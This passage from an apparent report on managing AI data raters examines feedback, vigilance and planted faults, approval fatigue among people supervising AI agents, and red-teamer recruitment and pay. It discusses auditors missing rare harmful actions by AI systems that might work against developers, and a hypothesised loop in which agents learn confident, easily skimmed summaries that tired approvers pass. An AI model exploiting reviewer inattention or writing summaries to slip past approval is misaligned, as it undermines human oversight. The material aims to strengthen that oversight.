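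Eight tutors on one course can reveal problems a manager might not have thought of, but they can't show how common those problems are. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, and the eighth's rating stayed the same. If ratings were equally likely to rise or fall, seven rises and no falls would happen less than 1% of the time. But mastery was one of five characteristics measured, every tutor got all the changes at once, and no comparison group kept the old screen. Practice or the approaching end of term could also have raised the ratings.

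The tutors had also used the new screen for only about three weeks, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work rather than how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Their findings are a good reason to test a filter and a sharing page elsewhere, but it is too early to expect either to improve oversight.

### When knowing the purpose changes the answer

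Telling raters what their work is for can change the answers they give as well as how much they do. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs that player money. Some players learned that their decisions would train an AI to make offers.

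According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' university faculty, each of the five experiments had about 200 to 300 participants and involved sums of $1 to $6. People who thought they were training the AI held out for fair offers more often, even at a cost to themselves and whether or not they could benefit from the training. They kept doing this when they played again and knew that their choices no longer trained anything.

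The participants' motives are uncertain because the researchers didn't ask about them. In WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that some people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the AI's future. In 2025 the same researchers published *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, which reports three more experiments on whether the change in behavior is intuitive or deliberate.

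Knowing what the labels are for should matter little when the question is factual, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how the label will be used. It matters more when a project collects preferences. Suppose a user asks for a joke about his boss, and a rater must choose between a rude joke and a mild one. The rude one makes her laugh, but she picks the mild one because she thinks an AI should be polite. If 60% of raters would choose the mild joke when they think about training and 50% when they think about what they enjoy, the reward model will learn a score gap of about 0.4 between the jokes instead of zero.

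That is an error if the developer wants to predict which joke people enjoy. If the developer wants a chatbot that behaves as people think it should, the answers are the right data, and data on what made raters laugh would have been misleading. Developers can avoid the problem by asking the question they mean, such as "Which joke would you rather receive?" or "Which joke should the assistant send?" Hiding the fact that the answers train an AI would be a poor remedy, because most raters would guess and they have a right to know what they are contributing to.

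### Purposes that raters reject and clients who stay hidden

None of these experiments gave raters a purpose that most people would find objectionable. The closest was the plan to replace student assistants. Volunteers who read about it did fewer photographs but spent longer on each one, so the result is weak evidence that an unwelcome purpose lowers effort. The theories of motivation still predict that it would. In Vroom's terms, helping to build a system that a rater considers harmful is an outcome with negative valence for her, and the better she works, the more she contributes to it.

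A rater who opposes the surveillance of protesters might need the money too much to refuse a job outlining faces in crowds. She could do it badly instead, and the project's managers would see only a fall in accuracy. Some raters also believe that they are training their own replacements. Managers should let raters turn down work whose purpose they object to and move to other work without losing pay or standing. The project will lose some raters this way, but they are the ones whose work managers had most reason to worry about.

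Keeping the purpose secret avoids these refusals at first, but it also takes the choice away from people who would have refused and loses the extra participation that a good purpose brings. Raters who aren't given an explanation may supply their own. One of Chandler and Kapelner's workers correctly guessed that the "objects of interest" were cells. A rater who guesses that harmless photographs are for a weapon has the same reason to stop trying as one who knows it.

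Many clients insist on confidentiality because they don't want competitors to learn what they are building. Confidentiality usually requires hiding the client's name, and sometimes the product, but seldom every fact about the purpose. Chandler and Kapelner hired their workers under an alias, and telling them the purpose of the work still increased participation and output. This shows that a stated purpose can motivate people who don't know the client's name, although a single experiment with a very attractive purpose doesn't prove that anonymity is harmless.

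A project could therefore ask the client for permission to disclose the kind of system the labels will train, the people it will affect and any uses that the contract rules out. The description "software that helps vans to brake for pedestrians" reveals little confidential information, but it lets a rater see why a half-hidden pedestrian matters and decide whether she objects to the work. "Improving AI" is too vague for either purpose. If raters might object to the client itself, as with an arms manufacturer, the project should at least disclose the industry. If the client forbids even that, the project should tell raters that the purpose is confidential, rather than substitute a more pleasant one.

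### A model briefing and feedback message

A briefing for the pedestrian task might read:

> Your boxes will help to train software that brakes delivery vans when someone is in the way. The people it most often misses are partly hidden, for example behind a parked car. Please look for them even when the photograph seems finished. The client has asked us not to name it, but its contract with us does not allow it to use these labels for surveillance or weapons. If you would rather not work on this project, you can choose another from the list, and your pay rate and record will stay the same. On some photographs, we check your boxes against ones that two experienced raters have agreed on. We will tell you each Monday how you did, and each time the engineers retrain the software we will tell you what changed.

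The briefing links the purpose of the work to something the rater can do on the next photograph, as the participant who looked for unfairly failed students did. It should appear where raters work, with a short reminder between batches, since Chandler and Kapelner's workers saw theirs repeatedly. When raters compare answers, it should also state whose preference the developer wants, without hinting at which kind of answer would please the client.

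The weekly message covers accuracy and impact separately:

> Last week you boxed 44 of the 50 pedestrians in our check photographs. Four of the six you missed were behind parked vehicles. Here are those photographs, with the missing boxes in red. If you think one of our boxes is wrong, you can tell us and a person will look at it. The engineers have retrained the software with the September photographs, which you and 59 other raters labelled. In a test on 200 partly hidden pedestrians, it missed 31, compared with 40 when trained without the September photographs. It still does badly at night, so the next batch has more night scenes.

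The comparison with and without the September photographs is necessary because software often improves for other reasons, and raters shouldn't get credit for someone else's work. The message also acknowledges that 60 people contributed. If the client hasn't used the labels yet, project managers should tell raters so and give a date. If the client has dropped the labels, managers should tell raters that too, and explain why. Reviewers need the same information about particular corrections, such as that the team accepted three of their five comments and rejected two because the assistant is supposed to withhold full solutions. Reviewers can learn from the rejections what standard they are working to.

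### Testing whether the messages work

A project can test the effects of explaining the work's purpose, giving accuracy feedback and reporting the work's impact at the same time. It randomly gives each rater either the full briefing or a plain description of the task, then makes separate random draws to decide who gets accuracy feedback and who hears about the impact, so every rater counts towards all three comparisons. The project keeps pay, labelling rules and hidden checks the same for everyone. It also includes in the plain description what kind of system the labels train, so that all raters can still object.

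The project should record how many people accept the work, how many items they complete, how accurate they are on hidden golden questions and how many leave. It should compare accuracy over the same part of each rater's work, such as the first ten items, because a message that keeps people working longer can lower their average. It should also check whether the people who left were less accurate to begin with, because losing weak raters could look like an improvement in those who stayed.

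Detecting a small effect takes many raters. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across raters, the project needs about 350 raters, half with the message and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. With 100 raters, the smallest gain it could detect that reliably is between 5 and 6 points. Adjusting for each rater's accuracy before the test can halve the number required if earlier accuracy predicts later accuracy well. A team of eight is too small for such a test, and its manager would learn more by asking each person what they think happens to their work.

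Projects that collect preferences need a further test, because golden questions won't reveal whether telling raters the purpose has changed their opinions. All the raters would know that their answers train an AI, but a random half would see a reminder beside each comparison. The project would decide beforehand what to measure, such as how often raters choose the more cautious reply, and compare the two halves over many pairs of replies. If the reminder changes raters' choices, the developer has to decide which half answered the question it meant to ask.

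## Arranging sessions against boredom and fatigue

A rater who knows what the boxes she draws are for, and wants them to be right, may still look less closely at the three-hundredth photograph than at the third. The order of the items, the length of the session, its breaks and the number of faults she expects to find can all affect how long she keeps looking.

### Boredom, fatigue and the vigilance decrement

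Boredom is the unpleasant, listless feeling of having to attend to something uninteresting. Mental fatigue is a temporary decline in the ability to concentrate after a long effort. Changing the work, for example from labelling photographs of streets to labelling photographs of harbours, helps to tell them apart, because the change revives a bored rater but a tired one still needs a rest.

A project can measure the vigilance decrement, which is the fall in detection of rare events as a monitoring session goes on. Boredom, fatigue or both could cause it. Most of the classic experiments used brief signals, which people missed for good if their attention lapsed. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, an image in a screening task stays on the screen until the person moves on. A rater checking photographs can therefore recover from a lapse by looking again, so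 the classic results apply less directly to that rater than to someone watching a live feed.

### Two explanations of why attention runs down

One explanation for raters' declining attention is that concentrating uses up a limited supply of attention, which rest restores. The other is that the supply stays the same while the alternatives become more attractive. Suppose that reading the next item closely is worth 30 cents to a rater, after allowing for the effort. At nine o'clock, looking at her phone is worth 10 cents. By ten, it is worth 35 cents because messages have arrived and the items are no longer new, so she prefers her phone even though she could still read closely.

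The two explanations make different predictions about what would help her at ten o'clock.

| Change | If her attention is depleted | If the alternatives have become more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet rest | Helps | Helps little, since the messages are still waiting |
| A break to answer messages | Helps only as far as it is restful | Helps, because it removes the main alternative |
| Different work that is just as demanding | Helps little | Helps, because the new work is more interesting |
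| An extra 10 cents for each careful item | Helps little, or only for a while | Helps at once |

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) cites research on overtime which found that motivation affected fatigue more than hours worked did. That favours the second explanation, although tired people may also lose their motivation. Both explanations could be partly right. A tired rater might work well for ten minutes to earn a bonus and then do worse, so a project that tests extra pay late in a session should measure accuracy until the session ends.

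### Why raters miss rare faults

Even a fresh, interested rater tends to miss rare faults. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find targets in simulated baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed rose four-fold when targets appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

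It can be sensible for raters to stop checking an item early when faults are rare. Suppose a quick look finds 70% of faults. If half the items contain a fault, an item that passes the quick look still has a 23% chance of containing one, so a second look is worth the trouble. If only 1% of items contain a fault, that chance is 0.3%, and a rater who learns this from experience will move on sooner.

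Boredom can't be the only reason people miss rare targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments in which people looked for a common target and a rare one in the same session. They missed the rare one more often, though a general loss of alertness should have affected both.

How often each kind of fault appears matters, as well as the overall fault rate. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 kinds of illegal item each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these items, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches an AI system's arithmetic errors could similarly miss the one answer in a thousand that reveals a customer's address.

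After pressing "nothing there" fifty times in a row, a rater may press it again out of habit even while noticing the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last response and found that they caught many of these mistakes. Any project can add an undo button. It won't help a rater who never looked at the right part of the image, though, and in other experiments making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets more often than common ones.

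Pay can shift attention towards rare faults. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect. A bonus for rare faults is therefore worth trying, but it probably can't make up for their rarity by itself.

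Supervising AI systems often means looking for rare faults. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, considers people who audit the actions of AI systems that might be working against their developers. It warns that these auditors will find it hard to keep paying attention because nearly everything they see will be fine, and it includes how to reduce this problem among its research questions.

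### Adding known faults

If raters miss faults because the faults are rare, a project can plant extra ones. Airports already do this with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns and explosives to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener immediately when she has found one. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also improve detection of the real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among 11 or 12 L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each with a T that they circled in red after the student had answered. Students found more of the ordinary Ts when the planted ones were included, and did not wrongly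 report a T any more often.

The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os and every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. This may be because planting targets changed where students looked first. In a later eye-tracking experiment, they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but did not inspect more of each display. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Planting only arithmetic errors is therefore unlikely to help reviewers find more privacy leaks.

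Suppose a project has 1,000 items, of which 10 contain a fault. Adding 90 known faults raises the fault rate from 1% to 100/1,090, or about 9%. To estimate the effect, assume that raters would miss 7% of faults if half the items had one. The four-fold rise in Wolfe's experiment then implies 28% at a fault rate of 1%. If misses fall by the same amount each time the fault rate doubles,

share missed = 28% − 3.7% × log₂(fault rate in per cent),

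which gives 16% at a fault rate of 9%. A rater would catch 8.4 of the 10 real faults instead of 7.2.

Becker's results suggest a smaller gain. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter. The same cut here would mean catching 7.9 real faults. Even that may be optimistic, because a quarter of the displays in that experiment had planted targets.

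The table assumes that each item takes one minute and raters earn $15 an hour. Students in Becker's first experiment spent about 8% longer on displays without a target when the work included extra trials with feedback, but those in the eye-tracking experiment did not, so the table gives the added cost as a range.

| Arrangement | Real faults caught, out of 10 | Good items wrongly flagged | Added cost of reviewing |
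|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, no planted faults | 7.2 | 10 | None |
| One rater, 90 planted faults | 7.9 to 8.4 | 10 to 30 | $23 to $44 |
| Two raters working independently | Up to 9.2 | Up to 20 | $250 |

Planting faults costs about $19 to $65 for each additional real fault found, not counting the cost of making the planted faults. The estimate of false alarms is uncertain. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in an earlier set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. If false alarms tripled from 10 to 30 and each took five minutes to check, the project would pay another $25.

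Having two people check everything costs far more, about $125 for each extra fault caught, and the figure of 9.2 assumes that they don't tend to miss the same faults. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether double checking overcomes rarity. Still, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not make screening more sensitive than using two screeners. A second rater may be worth paying for if a missed fault could kill someone.

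All these experiments involved looking for shapes or objects. Planted faults may help less when a reviewer has to read an AI agent's log and understand what the agent did. A project can measure the effect by planting faults in a random half of its batches and having experts recheck a sample of the real items from both halves. When raters see AI suggestions, the planted faults are sentinel tasks, and a bonus for catching them gives raters another reason to look.

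### Task order and variety

In *Paintings, Not Noise*, Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether mixing up the items reduces boredom. Their 176 participants were experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who judged whether each of 44 magazine advertisements for cars showed human relations, social status, joy, and freedom or mobility. Each worker received a flat $9.15 for about an hour, including training and a questionnaire.

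One group answered a single question for all 44 advertisements before starting the next question. Another answered all four questions about one advertisement before moving on. The rest saw the 176 combinations of question and advertisement in random order.

| | One question at a time | One image at a time | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, as workers rated it (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
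| Freedom in how they worked (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Boredom (0–1) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Correct labels per minute | 14.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 |

Random order was mathematically the most varied, but workers rated it the least varied. Knaeble and colleagues compare it to an image of randomly coloured dots, which looks duller than a painting with a few blocks of colour. Workers who went one image at a time also produced 15% more correct labels per minute than those given a random order. All three groups were about 85% accurate, so the gain came from speed. A simpler explanation for the gain is that workers in the random group had to take in a new picture, and usually a new question, at every step.

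The difference in boredom between random order and one question at a time narrowly missed statistical significance, and it remains unclear which of the two orderly arrangements is better. The researchers allowed 25 minutes for labelling, but at these speeds the average worker needed only 10 to 12, which is hardly long enough to get tired. The experiment supports grouping similar items and changing the type of work after a block of them, but it doesn't show that grouping keeps raters accurate through an afternoon.

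Knaeble and colleagues also apply their result to software that sends a rater the items an AI model is least sure about, one by one. They argue that the sequence looks random to the rater. They didn't test such software, but a project that uses it could collect a few dozen uncertain items and sort them before showing them to raters.

### Breaks and session length

Evidence on when raters should take breaks is scarce. In a 2015 paper, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues proposed adding short diversions to crowd work, and Hata and colleagues list that paper among attempts to keep workers from leaving. Keeping workers longer is useful, but diversions could do that by making the job more pleasant without making workers more accurate.

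Hata and colleagues also cite an older data-entry experiment in which people misjudged how much rest they needed. They returned from short breaks before they had recovered, and their work suffered. This is a reason to schedule paid breaks instead of relying on raters to take them. A rater on a piece rate loses money whenever she rests, so telling her to stop when she feels tired has little effect.

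These findings don't establish how many minutes a rater can work well without a break. The answer probably depends on the task, and a project can find it by randomly assigning raters to sessions of 30, 60 or 90 minutes. The project should compare accuracy at the same point in each session, such as the last ten minutes, and include raters who stopped early.

### Steady quality among people who stay

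The largest dataset on long-term labelling seems to show that fatigue is a minor problem. Hata and colleagues followed three labelling projects on Mechanical Turk for three to nine months. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The busiest 1% of those describing images each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

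| Task | People who did any | People who did at least 100 tasks | Their accuracy at the start | Their accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy barely changed, and checkers became about 25% faster. A worker's accuracy on her first five tasks predicted her accuracy in the final tenth of her work to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

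But the accuracy figures describe only workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours. That was a quarter of the people who described images and about 5% of those who did the other tasks. Anyone who tired quickly could leave before reaching 100. Suppose 40% of raters can stay at 92% accuracy indefinitely, while the rest would fall to 80% if they continued. Average accuracy stays close to 92% if the second group leaves as soon as they begin to tire, but falls to about 85% if their contracts prevent them from leaving.

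An experiment by Hata and colleagues shows how readily crowdworkers leave. They gave 1,134 people further checking work. To have it accepted, some workers had to keep their recent accuracy on items with known answers above 96%, and others above 70%. Half of each group could see their score and the threshold. The stricter threshold didn't make people more accurate. Of the 267 who could see the 96% threshold, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Nearly everyone who could see the 70% threshold carried on even after falling below it.

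The experiment tested acceptance rules rather than tiredness, so it doesn't prove that tired workers left the original projects. Scores probably held steady both because some workers could sustain their quality and because others left. People who stayed for weeks kept up their standard, which is good evidence that decline isn't inevitable but weak evidence about raters who have to finish a shift. Hata and colleagues contrast crowdworkers with American airmen, whose performance deteriorated over long mandatory shifts.

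Workers may also have become less careful in ways the figures don't show. The figures compare the start and end of a worker's whole time on a task, so they can't show a drop in the last half-hour of each session. The score for checking is not very sensitive either, because about 88% of the questions and answers were right according to the majority, and a worker who approved everything would have scored about the same. About 7% of the people describing images began to repeat phrases that were often true but fitted almost any picture. Projects that want varied descriptions should measure repetition as well as accuracy.

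### Approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf, often ask for permission before deleting a file, running a program or sending a message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people receive so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

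The paper by Mitchell and colleagues reviews existing research and argues for a position, but reports no new experiment. The best-documented part of their argument is that some people find the work hard to attend to. Software developers have described supervising coding agents as stultifying. Research the paper cites also found experienced developers taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These accounts establish that the problem exists, but not how common it is, how quickly it sets in or how many harmful actions people approve as a result.

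Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires. Some of their evidence is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible given how such training works, but they present it as a risk and don't report an agent that changed in this way.

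Much of the inattention blamed on fatigue may instead come from the rarity of harmful requests. A user who has approved 300 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and may approve it without reading it even when well rested, so a break would not help her. A project can check for this by planting harmful requests throughout the day in a test system, where approving them does no damage. If people miss as many in the first ten minutes as in the last ten, the project should address the rarity of harmful requests before changing the timetable.

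### Rotation, workload limits and fewer reviews

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long jobs between several people. Their recommendations draw on earlier research into attention and automation, and the combination is untested on people supervising agents. Rotation is still a reasonable choice where a project has enough kinds of work. Knaeble's results suggest rotating after a block of similar items instead of after every item. The new task should also require something different of the reviewer, because moving her from one stream of almost faultless logs to another gives her little relief.

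A limit on reviews per hour protects raters from having to skim, but it doesn't keep them interested. The project should base the limit on how long careful reviewers take when they are fresh. It also has to hire more people or review less, because otherwise a backlog will build up and managers will be tempted to lift the limit.

Reviewing fewer items can help by saving time and making faults more common among those that remain. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The developer gives it standing permission for harmless actions such as reading public web pages, and automatic checks handle other routine requests. That leaves 250 requests for a human reviewer, including all 10 harmful ones, so the share of harmful requests rises from 1% to 4%. By the earlier formula, the reviewer would catch 7.9 of the harmful requests instead of 7.2, while checking a quarter as many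 requests.

The gain disappears if the filter lets through one of the ten harmful requests. The reviewer would then catch about 7.1 of them, slightly fewer than by reviewing everything, though she would have three-quarters of her time free to look more closely. A project should therefore have people review a random sample of the requests its filter lets through, to find out what it misses. A project can also reduce interruptions by asking for approval of related actions in a batch. The reviewer can then see their combined effect, but this is suitable only when she can still stop or undo the actions.

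### A sample shift plan

This plan is for hourly-paid raters who check AI output for rare faults. The half-hour limit on each block is a cautious starting point, since no experiment described here establishes the right length. A project whose output includes distressing material needs further limits.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:15 | Look at an example of each kind of fault, including the rarest |
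| 9:15–9:45 | Check for rare faults |
| 9:45–9:55 | Paid break away from the screen |
| 9:55–10:25 | Check for rare faults |
| 10:25–11:10 | Compare pairs of answers, grouped by subject |
| 11:10–11:25 | Paid break |
| 11:25–11:55 | Check for rare faults |
| 11:55–12:30 | Discuss disputed items with other raters |
| 12:30–13:15 | Lunch |
| 13:15–13:45 | Check for rare faults |
| 13:45–13:55 | Paid break |
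| 13:55–14:40 | Label items without AI suggestions |
| 14:40–15:00 | Look again at items she marked as uncertain |

A rater who checks for rare faults for two hours a day, at one item a minute, sees 120 items. About 10 of these are planted if the project adds 90 to every 1,000. A team of 20 would see about 1,000 planted faults in a five-day week, or about 333 in each ten-minute third of the half-hour blocks. If the team usually catches 80%, a fall of 10 percentage points between the first third and the last would be more than three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be chance. One rater sees only about 17 planted faults in each third over the week, so the same fall in her results could easily be chance.

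Shorter review times alone don't reliably show that raters have become less careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, but the workers Hata studied got faster through practice without becoming less accurate. Similarly, raters may overrule the AI less often because they are paying less attention or because the AI has improved. Checking whether they catch planted faults helps to distinguish inattention from these other explanations.

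| What the project measures over several weeks | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Raters catch at least 10 points fewer planted faults at the end of a block than at the start | Boredom or fatigue within the block | Try blocks of 20 minutes |
| They catch fewer in the afternoon than in the morning, even at the start of a block | Fatigue over the day | Move the checking earlier or shorten the shift |
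| They miss many from the first minutes of the day | Rarity, unclear guidelines or lack of skill | Give clearer examples; plant more faults or add a second rater |
| They catch common kinds of fault and miss a rare kind | The rare kind seldom comes to mind | Plant more of that kind |
| They work faster, and catch as many planted faults as before | Practice | Nothing |
| They overrule the AI less often and also miss more planted faults | Habitual approval | Filter out routine items and rotate sooner |
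| They flag twice as many good items as before | They expect too many faults | Plant fewer, or clarify what counts as a fault |

The project should also count how many raters leave or ask for other work, and keep the results of those who have left in the data, so that their departure doesn't look like an improvement. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge individuals. Raters will be more willing to say they are tired if the project uses the figures to change the timetable and doesn't deduct pay for a bad afternoon.

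## Recruiting and looking after red-teamers

A rater who has spent all morning drawing boxes around pedestrians in photographs needs a break and perhaps a different kind of photograph to label. A red-teamer may need more support than that, because her job is to make an AI system produce disturbing output.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI homework helper for children, and a red-teamer has to find out whether it could encourage a pupil to hurt himself. She has to imagine the pupil, write as he would and hope for a bad answer. If she gets one, she reads it closely, records how she got it and starts again. A labeller might see something just as unpleasant, but he wouldn't have tried to get it or counted it as a success.

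Red-teaming is also harder to specify than labelling. Labelling guidelines can define what counts as a pedestrian, but a red-teamer is looking for faults that nobody has thought of yet. Golden questions are of limited use for the same reason. A manager therefore depends heavily on the red-teamer's own motivation to find faults.

### What draws people to the work

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were trying to make chatbots misbehave in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Asked about their purpose, one replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another would wonder whether a model would do something odd, then spend an hour or two finding out.

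Many interviewees were also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see that a chatbot's safeguards fail against a clever opponent. Several doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem, though it attracted most of the press coverage, and the interviewees often brought up misinformation and automated hacking instead. Someone with these concerns may lose interest if her manager has her collect insults for a month.

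Pay and reputation mattered too. Some interviewees did the work professionally, one hoped to be hired for it, and many liked the attention their finds got online. They also borrowed freely from one another and took care to give credit, so a project that stops its red-teamers from discussing their work with one another removes something they value.

These interviews explain why enthusiasts start. Inie and colleagues first approached the people who were most active in public discussions. The interviewees chose their own targets, could stop when they got bored, and usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. An employee in her sixth month on an assigned topic may have different reasons for carrying on. The sample was also overwhelmingly male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to talk.

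### Volunteers, crowd workers, employees and competitors

Organisations can recruit red-teamers from several sources. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare some of these in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that draws on their earlier research into content moderation and data work.

Volunteers bring a wide range of experience. More than 2,000 people, including novices who could not program, took part in a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. But such events take a lot of organising, and volunteers get only the protection that the organisers choose to provide. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking people from marginalised groups to draw on their own mistreatment, unpaid, can become exploitative. Their experience may help them find faults in a model's output, but it may also make those faults painful to read.

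Crowd workers are quick to recruit, and organisers can pay them for their time. However, the organisers may know little about the workers' expertise. If a crowd worker gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, she and the organisers may both be unable to tell whether the explanation would work.

Employees usually have more secure jobs and better access to the system, but they may not feel able to refuse an unpleasant assignment. They can also know the system too well. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers have already defended it.

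Prize competitions attract people who enjoy a contest. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues describe, contestants nearly always had to make a model produce one fixed phrase. This makes scoring easy, but it may keep contestants from looking for other faults. Competitions also pay poorly. If 500 people spend 20 hours each competing for $50,000, they earn an average of $5 an hour, and most earn nothing.

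| Who does the work | Best use | What the organiser has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Bringing in experiences that the staff lack | Little control over coverage; support ends with the event |
| Crowd workers | Many conversations in a short time | Unknown expertise; pay that rewards haste |
| Employees | Repeated testing with access to the system | Inability to refuse; habits shared with the developers |
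| Prize competitors | A narrow target that is easy to score | Unpaid hours; exposure that nobody records |

Red-teamers have to be free to succeed. In Ren's study, red-teaming usually began after the developers had finished building the product, so a serious fault meant expensive changes. Two red-teamers from outsourcing firms felt pressure to let the defending team win. One said his boss had hinted at this by the fifth day of testing. The other said furious managers ordered his team to stop after it broke into a weather-forecasting system. In Vroom's terms, success had a negative valence for these red-teamers. A manager can reduce this pressure by starting tests earlier and having red-teamers report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

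### Anthropic's red team of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail a large early red team at Anthropic, the AI developer. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The recruits talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn, the assistant offered two replies and the red-teamer picked the worse one. After each conversation, red-teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

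Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, which was California's minimum wage at the time. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. The instructions warned people about what they might see, told them to choose topics within their own tolerance, and suggested taking breaks, going for walks and limiting their hours.

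The team produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Those people averaged more than 600 attacks each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. A red team of 324 can therefore be much less varied than its size suggests, and a few members can see most of the harmful replies.

In a follow-up task, reviewers read 1,000 of these conversations, judged whether each attack had succeeded and labelled its subject. Ganguli and colleagues considered this riskier than attacking, because reviewers had to read harmful conversations they hadn't helped write. The researchers restricted the task to Upwork freelancers, whom they knew better, paid them at least $20 an hour and set no quota. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a group chat with one another and the researchers.

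The researchers also sent reviewers an optional survey about how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). "Upset" averaged 0.31, "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" 0.24 each, and "hostile" 0.16. "Attentive" averaged highest, at 1.73. "Inspired" averaged 0.92, although several reviewers wrote that they found the tasks fun or wanted more of them.

This is encouraging, but it covers few people. The 49 responses came from a pool of 15 people, and the researchers didn't send these surveys to the hundreds of people on Mechanical Turk. They sent the first survey after ten tasks, or 100 conversations, so anyone who gave up sooner would have missed it. People who felt worse may also have been less likely to answer. An average can also hide one person's distress. The score would be 0.31 if 15 responses were mildly upset and the rest were zero, or if four were badly upset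 and the other 45 were zero.

These ratings describe reviewers who were paid by the hour, had company and were allowed to skip, though later writers have sometimes taken them as evidence about red-teamers in general. Ganguli and colleagues do report that their red-teamers enjoyed the work, but they published scores only for the reviewers.

### Paying for successes

Some of Anthropic's crowd workers reused one template, changing a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, which rose with the number of sets a worker finished. The fee did not depend on whether an attack worked, so this is evidence about piece rates rather than payment per success.

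Paying per success would probably make the problem worse. Suppose a red-teamer finds a fault first thing in the morning. If each variation on it takes five minutes to try and 80% of them work, she could record about 77 more successes in an eight-hour day. Her colleague looks for new kinds of fault and finds one every two hours. The table compares their pay for the day. For simplicity, the first red-teamer's original find counts as one new kind of fault and is not included in the 77.

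| Pay scheme | 77 variations on one fault | Four new kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for each success | $770, plus $10 for the original | $40 |
| $200 for the first report of each kind | $200 | $800 |
| $30 an hour | $240 | $240 |
| $30 an hour, plus $50 for each new kind | $290 | $440 |

The developer learns far more from the colleague, who earns almost nothing under payment per success. A few variations are useful because they show how far a fault extends, but the project can ask for those separately.

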